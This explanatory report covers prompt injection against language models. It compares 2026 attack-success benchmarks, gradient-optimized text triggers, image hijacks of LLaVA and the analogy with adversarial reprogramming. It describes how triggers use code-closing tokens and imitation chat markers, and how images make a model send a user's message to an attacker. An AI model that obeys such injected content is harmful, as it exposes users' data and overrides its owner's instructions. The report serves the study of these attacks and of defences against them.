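Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares several models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark by the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

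| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9 |

These figures depend on which attacks the benchmark contains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Gray Swan results for 1,810 attacks that include some from a later contest. On that set, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% instead of 20.0%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 8.5%, so Astra's rate can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%.

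Even the ranking can change. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the reverse of the order in the table. Its direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

On OpenAI's latest tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of the indirect attacks and 99.99% of the direct ones. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist injection, so the tests probably contain kinds of attack that Astra was trained on. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks is better evidence because another organisation collected them.

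### Attackers who adapt

According to Anthropic's card, testing a model only against a fixed collection of known attacks can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic therefore also used attackers that refine their methods. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice. The browser test used attacks by professional testers. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded. The results are for the models with extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting.

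| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03 (23 of 40) | 0.56 (13 of 40) | 0.18 (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14 (7 of 14) | 0.54 (1 of 14) | 0.25 (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5 (81 of 129) | 3.70 (11 of 129) | 0 (0 of 129) |

The safeguards work separately from the model's own judgement. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a classifier also blocked dangerous actions the model tried to take.

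The attacks succeed unevenly, which the averages don't show. In the browser test, 3.70% of 1,290 attempts succeeded, or about 48, all in the same 11 scenarios. More than 40% of the attempts in those scenarios worked. A real attacker would do best to look for such a weak spot, although Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection with every attempt.

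A model that is robust in one setting may be weak in another. Injections succeeded against Mythos 5 in 0.45% of coding attempts and 29.7% of browser attempts without safeguards. VentureBeat found a similar split in the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. The attacks never worked in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, they had a success rate of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

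The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the browser test, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result required the full set of safeguards, and about 2% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. In the coding test, attacks succeeded in four of 40 scenarios even with safeguards on. The article also notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the Opus 5 results don't contradict this.

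The safeguards have improved along with the models. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests with Opus 4.5, an attacker that combined many known techniques succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% when the model had the old safeguards, and 1.4% when it had the improved ones.

### Searching for a trigger

Pasquini and colleagues divide an injection into a payload, which is the request the attacker wants the model to carry out, and an execution trigger, which is the extra text that makes the model treat the payload as an instruction. In a handwritten attack, the trigger is usually a sentence telling the model to disregard its task. To optimize the attack, they used a computer search to look for tokens to replace that sentence.

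Write r for the attacker's request, M(r) for the answer the model gives when r is its only input, and T(t, r) for an application's whole prompt with the trigger t and the request pasted into its data slot. The search looks for the t that maximizes

average of P( M(r) | T(t, r) )

over many requests and many applications. P is the probability the model gives to that answer, so the best trigger makes the model behave as if the attacker were its only user. An attacker using the 2018 method needed examples with known answers and a label mapping. Here, the model supplies its own target answers and no mapping is needed, because the answers are already in words.

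Much like Wallace and colleagues' search for universal triggers, the search uses the gradient to find candidate replacement tokens, so it needs the model's weights. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (2024) also assumes access to the weights, and notes that few researchers had looked for a single input that hijacks a model regardless of the prompt.

Pasquini and colleagues drew their requests from about 50,000 public instructions and generated prompts for translation, summarising, answering questions and working with code. The search typically took 150 to 250 rounds. They tested each finished 20-token trigger on 100 combinations of prompts and requests that they hadn't used in the search.

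On four open models from 2023 and 2024, the triggers worked 91% of the time on average. On every model, they were at least twice as effective as the best of 12 handwritten triggers. The largest gain, 500%, was on OpenChat 3.5, which had resisted the handwritten triggers unusually well. An attack counted as a success even if the model also carried out its original task.

The comparison gives the optimized triggers an advantage because the researchers fitted each one to the model they tested it on, while the handwritten triggers weren't made for any particular model. When they tried the trigger fitted to OpenChat on three other open models, it did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of them. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain because Mixtral, one of the four language models under attack, judged the answers, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand on only 20 examples.

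An attacker who starts the search from a handwritten trigger can get one that transfers better to other models but is slightly less successful on the target. The trigger made this way for OpenChat beat the handwritten ones by 170% on the other open models. Triggers also tended to keep working on models fine-tuned from the target.

The researchers also tried a harmless attack on a real service, HuggingChat. They hid a trigger in one researcher's personal web page and asked the chatbot who he was. It read the page and answered that he didn't exist and that they should look for Spiderman instead. They had made the trigger for Mixtral, but it also worked on the service's other four chat models. A single example is little evidence of how often this would happen.

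### What the search found

The triggers look like a jumble of words, bits of code and punctuation. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that many of them contain code that closes a block or a comment, which may make the model give less weight to the text before it. Others contain near-copies of the markers that the model's chat format uses for instructions, because the researchers had banned the exact markers from the search.

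They used these patterns to write a new trigger by hand. It beat the older handwritten triggers on all five models they tried, including GPT-4, whose weights they didn't have. Its success rate on GPT-4 was about five times that of the older triggers. An attacker can therefore use what they learn from an open model against a closed one, even if the optimized trigger itself doesn't transfer.

Two triggers that Pasquini and colleagues produced with the same settings shared only 5% of their tokens, so a filter based on a list of known attack phrases would be of little use. A filter could instead look for stray code in ordinary prose, but this would work less well on documents that are supposed to contain code. The researchers also recommend stripping outside text of anything that resembles a chat marker.

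Some triggers never reach the model because many applications cut long documents into chunks and pass on only the ones most relevant to the user's question. This can split an attack in two or leave it out. The researchers had designed their search partly to find triggers that would stay intact through this process. In a simulation with chunks of 500 characters, these triggers arrived intact about 80% of the time, more often than handwritten ones.

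### Images that steer a model

Images avoid the problem of discrete tokens because an attacker can change their pixels gradually. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, attacked LLaVA, an open model that takes a picture and text and answers in words. They kept its weights frozen and used gradients to adjust one picture x so that the model would produce a chosen output B(c) for many different user messages c:

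minimize the sum over c of L( M(x, c), B(c) )

Here M is the model and L is the usual loss for predicting text. This method is close to the 2018 one, with the picture as the adversarial program and the user's message in place of the handwritten digit.

The researchers tried three kinds of output. The first was a fixed sentence inviting the user to download something from a malicious website. The second was a command to email the user's own message to the attacker, so the output had to change with the input. The third was an answer to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The table gives the success rate on messages that the researchers hadn't used in training. For the middle rows, they limited how far any pixel value could move from an ordinary picture, on a scale from 0 to 255.

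| Input | Fixed sentence | Email the user's message | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture with no limit | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Change of at most 32 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Change of at most 8 | 99 | 73 | 92 |
| Change of at most 4 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| Change of at most 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ordinary picture | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Optimized text, no picture | 13.5 | 0 | 82 |

The attack works with changes of 4 and almost completely fails with changes of 2. Bailey and colleagues also confined the changes to a square patch. A patch covering 7% of the picture produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time but the email command only 4% of the time. A patch that could appear anywhere in the picture had to cover about half of the picture to produce the sentence reliably.

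The last row shows a search for 32 text tokens, the number LLaVA uses for a picture. The text did much worse than the pictures on the first two tasks, partly because of strict scoring. For the fixed sentence, the output had to match exactly, but most answers contained the right sentence followed by a few extra tokens. On harmful requests, where the test was whether the model made a reasonable attempt to help, the text scored 82% and the best picture 92%.

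### A picture in place of an instruction

Bailey and colleagues also trained a picture to have the same effect as a written instruction telling the model to believe that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They recorded the model's output probabilities when this instruction came before various messages, then adjusted the picture until the model produced similar probabilities with the picture in place of the instruction.

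With no limit on how much each pixel could change, the picture worked on 85% of 20 test questions, while the written instruction worked on all of them. The model also said that the river beside the tower was the Tiber, so the picture did more than make it repeat one sentence. When no pixel could change by more than 8, the success rate was 5%. Someone who can type the instruction would need the picture only to hide the instruction from a person or a text filter.

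None of the pictures worked on a model they weren't made for. Pictures made for LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, another open model, and pictures made for BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. The researchers then trained one picture on both LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP. It worked on 99.8% of messages to LLaVA and 80.6% of messages to InstructBLIP, but still on none to BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so training on more models might help.

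The researchers tried simple defences, adding random noise to the pictures or compressing them as JPEG files. The large movable patches still worked after heavy noise or compression, but pictures with fainter changes were easier to disrupt. The researchers had not trained any of the pictures to withstand these defences.

### Comparing the two routes

The two studies that tested both plain instructions and optimized inputs allow a comparison, but both used open models from 2023 and 2024 with no special protection against injection.

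| | Written instructions | Optimized text | Optimized picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any place the model reads text from | Weights of the target model | Weights of the target model |
| Cost | A few attempts by hand | 150 to 250 rounds of search | Up to 12 hours on one GPU |
| Success | Less than half that of optimized text (best of 12) | 91% on average | 94% to 100% for a fixed sentence with changes of 4 or more |
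| Transfer | One wording can work on several models | Weak, but better if the search starts from a written trigger | None to a new model |
| Text filters | Can search for known phrases | Can search for stray code and imitation markers | Can't detect it |

When an attacker has the target model's weights, optimized inputs are stronger than plain instructions. This is a danger for companies that build on open models, because an attacker can download the same weights and search for an input without sending the company any queries. Fine-tuning the model on the company's own data may not help much, since the triggers Pasquini and colleagues found often still worked after fine-tuning. A GPU of the kind Bailey and colleagues used costs around $2 an hour to rent, so 12 hours of training costs about $24.

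Written instructions are the better choice for an attacker who doesn't have the model's weights. The attacker can start immediately, revise the wording after each failure, and try it on any model that accepts text. Optimized images don't transfer to other models, optimized text transfers poorly, and training a pattern through queries alone achieved almost nothing on GPT-4o in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The attackers that developers use against their closed models therefore learn from the models' responses, and optimize by rewriting attacks instead of following gradients through the target.

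Neither study shows how optimized triggers would do against the defended models of 2026. The low rates for Opus 5 and Astra were measured with other kinds of attack, and resistance to those doesn't guarantee resistance to a gradient-based search by someone with the weights. Outsiders don't have the weights, so for now only the developers could run that test.

Some safeguards should work against both plain instructions and optimized inputs. A classifier that checks outgoing actions can block an email if it detects that the assistant is about to send private messages to a stranger, whether the attack was a polite sentence, a string of gibberish or a picture. A filter that checks incoming text has to detect the attack itself, in whichever form it arrives.

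## Where reprogramming resembles goal hijacking and where it does not

Pasquini and colleagues describe prompt injection as replacing a model's intended task with one the attacker chose. Elsayed and colleagues described their 2018 attack on image classifiers in almost the same terms. The table compares the most common form of each attack, which is a trained frame around a picture for reprogramming and a written instruction in a language model's input for prompt injection.

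| | Reprogramming a classifier | Hijacking a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| What the attacker gets | A function of the input | A function or one fixed output |
| Reuse | One frame works on many pictures | One instruction works on many requests |
| Defences against small changes | Almost no effect on a large frame | Don't apply to written text |
| Who supplies the input | The attacker, who is also the user | The owner, the user and the attacker each supply part |
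| Instructions to override | None | The owner's and often the user's |
| Preparation | Training on labelled examples | Writing a sentence |
| Reading the result | Needs a label mapping | The model answers or acts directly |
| Other models | Usually need a new program | Often respond to the same wording |

### What the two attacks share

Neither attacker changes the model's weights, so a provider who compared the deployed model with a saved copy would find no difference. Any evidence of either attack has to come from the inputs and outputs.

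Reprogramming and goal hijacking can both make a model compute a function the attacker chose, but some goal hijacks only make it print fixed text. In Perez and Ribeiro's tests, the attacks only had to make GPT-3 print a fixed string. *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of goal. With a static goal, the model gives every user the same text, such as a link to the attacker's website. With a semi-dynamic goal, it prints a fixed warning that leads into a response to the user's request. With a dynamic goal, it works the request into the attacker's message, for example by claiming that it can't help with the request until the user sends more private information.

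Even the dynamic goals are mostly templates with the request pasted in. An instruction to find the user's latest bank statement and email the balance to a stranger is closer to reprogramming, because the attacker doesn't know the balance in advance.

Reuse matters in both attacks, but for different reasons. The 2018 attacker wants to classify many digits without training a new frame for each. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page needs it to work with many different requests, because they don't know what the page's visitors will ask their assistants.

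The two attacks are less alike when it comes to defences. Adversarial training made almost no difference to the 2018 attack, and it doesn't apply to a written instruction, which doesn't change any pixels. However, the image hijacks that Bailey and colleagues trained for LLaVA can be faint enough to fall within the range adversarial training covers, so the defence applies in principle, but it works poorly. Bailey and colleagues point out that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under attack, with no pixel changing by more than 8 out of 255, rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

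### Who controls the input

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes an application's output as

F(p ‖ d)

where F is the model, p is the owner's prompt, d is the data, and ‖ means joining them end to end. In the paper's example, p tells a software agent to fix the problems in a bug report, and d is the report, which a stranger may have written.

In the 2018 attack, the attacker supplied both parts of the classifier's input X̃ + P, the digit and the frame. In the bug-fixing agent, the owner's prompt corresponds to the frame because it is the fixed text that sets the task. The attacker controls only the content placed inside that prompt, which has to override it. Direct injection falls between the two cases. A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to write code is both the attacker and the user, but the owner's prompt is still part of the input.

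Reprogramming a classifier uses its provider's computing power or damages the provider's reputation, while an indirect injection can expose the private messages of someone who only asked for a summary. A reprogrammer reads the classifier's labels directly, but an attacker who plants instructions in a web page usually can't see the assistant's answers. That attacker needs the assistant to send the information out, so the assistant's owner can also defend against the attack by blocking or checking outgoing messages.

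An attacker who targets someone else's assistant may also need to keep it doing its original job, so that the user doesn't notice. *Soft Prompts Go Hard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes faint changes to images that slant a model's answers. The model must still answer the user's question correctly, but in a positive or negative tone, or with an advertisement added. To train an image, the researchers had GPT-4 models write questions about it and answers with the required slant, then adjusted the pixels until the model under attack gave similar answers. Reprogramming a classifier doesn't have this constraint, because the attacker doesn't need it to keep doing its original task.

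### Instructions and authority

A classifier applies the same function to every picture and has no instructions to override. The adversarial program only moves the input to a region where that function happens to be useful to the attacker. A language model also computes one fixed function of its tokens, but its training makes the result depend on who appears to have written each part of the text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes injections as text that competes with or overrides system instructions. Some injections imitate earlier turns of the conversation so that the attacker's words seem to come from a more trusted source. No image attack on a classifier works this way, because a classifier does not treat some pixels as coming from a more trusted source than others.

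Cerreta and Costa call a repurposed classifier a "confused deputy", a term from computer security for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. The term suits an email assistant much better, because the assistant can open the user's inbox and the attacker can't. The classifiers Cerreta and Costa attacked had no accounts or files to misuse.

Both kinds of model have the weakness that program and data arrive through the same channel. The software developer Simon Willison wanted to send GPT-3 its instructions and its data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted them separately, but attackers could still inject instructions through the data. By April 2023, Willison thought that a real separation was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the existing design of language models.

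### Training a program or asking for a skill

An image classifier can't take instructions, so Elsayed and colleagues had to train a separate frame of pixels for each task. A user can simply ask a language model to translate a sentence, because the model's developer has already done the training.

A written instruction can only use abilities the model already has. By training a program, a reprogrammer may get the model to do something its owner never trained it to do, such as reading digits whose pixels have been scrambled.

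Zhang and colleagues' images blur this distinction. Some of them made LLaVA answer in Spanish or French, which it didn't do when asked in writing. The researchers suspect that Llama, the language model inside LLaVA, could already do this, and that the images recovered an ability that instructions no longer elicited.

The label mapping also limits what a reprogrammed classifier can do. The answer "goldfish" means "1" only to someone who has the attacker's mapping, so the result is useless until that person translates it. A hijacked assistant can send an email or run a command itself, so it can do harm without anyone interpreting its output.

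Instructions often work across models because the models have learned the same languages, whereas an adversarial program usually fits only one network.

### Image hijacks as adversarial programs

Optimized inputs make the best case for the analogy. Bailey and colleagues look for an image x̂ that satisfies

M(x̂, c) ≈ B(c)

for every user message c, where M is the model and B is the behaviour the attacker wants. This is the general form of reprogramming, with an input transformation that attaches the image to the message and an output mapping that does nothing. The training is similar too, with 52,000 example instructions in place of the labelled digits.

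The remaining difference is that the image hijacks mostly used abilities the model already had. Printing a sentence and copying a message into an email command are simple tasks for a language model. The researchers trained the Eiffel Tower image to imitate a written instruction, so it could at best match that instruction.

A stricter test would use a task the model fails when asked in plain words. For example, a researcher could scramble the pixels of digits, write them in the text as lists of numbers, and train an image to make the model classify them. If the image also worked on digits not used in training, that would be reprogramming in the full 2018 sense. The Spanish and French answers are a step in this direction, but the model probably already knew both languages.

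The optimized text triggers also seem to depend on conventions the model has learned, such as the code and imitation chat markers in Pasquini and colleagues' triggers. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) reports similar strings and calls one of the strategies "(re)programming". The term here means text that exploits the model's tendency to treat code as a domain with its own rules, not a trained input transformation. Another strategy, "role hacking", misleads the model about which parts of the text came from the system, the user or the model itself.

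### Plain requests as a counterexample

The analogy is weakest when someone hijacks a model by typing a polite request. The attacker uses no gradients, examples or program, and the model interprets the request correctly. It follows the request even though it should have ignored instructions from that person.

The kind of robustness that image researchers study wouldn't prevent goal hijacking. A language model that always responded in the same way to slightly different inputs could still obey an instruction on a web page, because that instruction changes the text in a large and meaningful way. Conversely, an optimized image might still reprogram a model that never obeyed written instructions from strangers.

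The analogy is reasonable as a description of the mathematics, since a sentence can be treated as an adversarial program that takes very little effort to produce. Ye and colleagues take a similar view of prompts used for ordinary adaptation in their unifying survey. But the analogy leaves out who wrote the input, which is the part of goal hijacking that matters most for security. If the owner types "translate this text" and a stranger's web page contains the same words, the two inputs may have the same effect on the model, but only the stranger's is an attack.

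### Turing completeness and why it doesn't give an attack

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting a transformer can be Turing complete. They constructed a single transformer and showed that for every computable function φ there is a prompt π such that, for every input x,

readout(generate(π · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

Here tokenize rewrites x in the model's 23-token alphabet, the dot joins it to the prompt, generate produces the model's full output, and readout extracts the answer. The equation closely matches the 2018 one, with readout in place of the label mapping.

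The prompt lists instructions for a simple machine with two strips of memory cells. Each instruction moves one cell left or right, writes a 0 or a 1, or jumps to another instruction depending on the current cell. The transformer writes down each step and rereads its notes to work out what the memory contains. It needs these notes because a transformer that has to answer immediately can't even determine whether the number of 1s is odd in strings of arbitrary length. An image classifier answers in a single pass, so it has no place to keep notes.

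Qiu and colleagues designed the transformer's weights to run these programs and assumed exact arithmetic. A commercial model's weights are not designed for this purpose, and its arithmetic is not exact. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) therefore used a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, and Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used Meta's Llama 4 in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*.

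In both papers, the model runs a Lag system, an old and very simple type of computer. It looks at the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, deletes the first symbol, and repeats. If a rule turns "ab" into "c", the string "abb" becomes "bbc". Lewandowski and colleagues used a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules that can simulate any other computer. Each query contains only a fixed system prompt and two symbols, so checking all 1,857 cases is enough to prove that the model follows the rules. With a prompt they found by automated trial and error, Llama 4 got every case right when it always chose its most likely token.

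Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a suitable prompt exists for any computable behaviour, and that failures to get a behaviour are in principle failures to find the prompt. An attacker gains little from this, for several reasons:

- The person running the Lag system controls the system prompt and the software that feeds the model two symbols at a time. Someone who plants text on a web page controls neither.
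- The answer comes out in the Lag system's symbols, so somebody has to decode it. A simulated program that wrote spam would produce only codes for the spam.
- The model works as a lookup table with 1,857 entries and uses none of its knowledge of language. To get a summary of a contract this way, the attacker would have to supply a program that summarises contracts, and could run it far more cheaply on a laptop.
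- The proof contains no opposing instructions, trained refusals or filters on the output. It establishes what a cooperative setup can compute, while an attacker has to get past an owner's defences.

What makes a hijacked assistant dangerous is its knowledge and its access to accounts, and Turing completeness adds nothing to either.

The 2026 paper's other experiment is much closer to reprogramming. Lewandowski and colleagues froze language models with random weights and trained an encoder, which translates the Lag system's symbols into inputs, and a decoder, which translates the outputs back. These correspond to the input transformation and label mapping in reprogramming. Above a certain size, which depended on the architecture, the untrained models followed all 1,857 rules. The encoder translates each symbol separately, so the frozen network has to do at least some of the work of combining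 the two symbols. The researchers conclude that training makes a language model more "programmable" but doesn't let it compute more. A trained model accepts English, without the trained encoder and decoder that an untrained one needs.

### The forecasts of 2018

Elsayed and colleagues predicted that an attacker might program a recurrent network by combining simple operations. Lewandowski and colleagues' untrained models included frozen recurrent networks, so this does work in the laboratory. But their experiment had no victim, and the trained models in both Lag system papers were given prompts rather than adversarial programs.

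Elsayed and colleagues also thought flexible reprogramming might extend the theft of computing power to almost any task. People now get customer service bots to write code, but they do this by asking the bot directly, without adversarial reprogramming.

The prediction that assistants could become spies or spam bots was right about the danger. Shepherd, reviewing the early reprogramming papers, called this example hypothetical. Bailey and colleagues later used images to make LLaVA produce a command to email the user's message to an attacker, and Zhang and colleagues used images to put spam into a model's answers. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, used altered images and sound recordings to make the rest of a conversation follow the attacker's instruction. These were laboratory demonstrations on open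 models, but Bailey and colleagues also cite earlier attacks that used written injections against real applications.

The 2018 paper was less accurate about the method. It predicted that attacks would need specially crafted inputs. This was correct for the image attacks, but most goal hijacking needs only ordinary language. Language models that reliably followed written instructions didn't exist at the time.

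A more hopeful prediction was that reusing trained networks would make machine learning systems more flexible and efficient. This has largely come true with prompt tuning, which lets one frozen model do many tasks by training a small set of vectors for each.

### Few researchers make the comparison

Security researchers usually trace prompt injection to attacks on databases and websites rather than to reprogramming. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the name comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an online form. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* adds cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and other visitors' browsers run it. Both resemble plain prompt injection more closely than reprogramming does, because in both a trusted system carries out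 commands contained in a stranger's data.

Researchers who discuss reprogramming alongside attacks on deployed models mostly compare it to something other than goal hijacking. *Mondrian* (2023), which describes a way to get cheaper access to a language model, links reprogramming to resale in a short section, noting that a reprogrammer could build their own service on someone else's model. It credits the 2018 attack to Ebrahimi instead of Elsayed. Cerreta and Costa distinguish their attack on classifiers from reprogramming partly because theirs needs only queries, but Tsai and colleagues had already reprogrammed commercial services using only queries in 2020.

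The papers with the most similar methods don't make the connection either. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its images as soft prompts and as a stronger form of prompt injection. Bailey and colleagues use nearly the same equation as Elsayed and colleagues did in 2018, but don't cite them.
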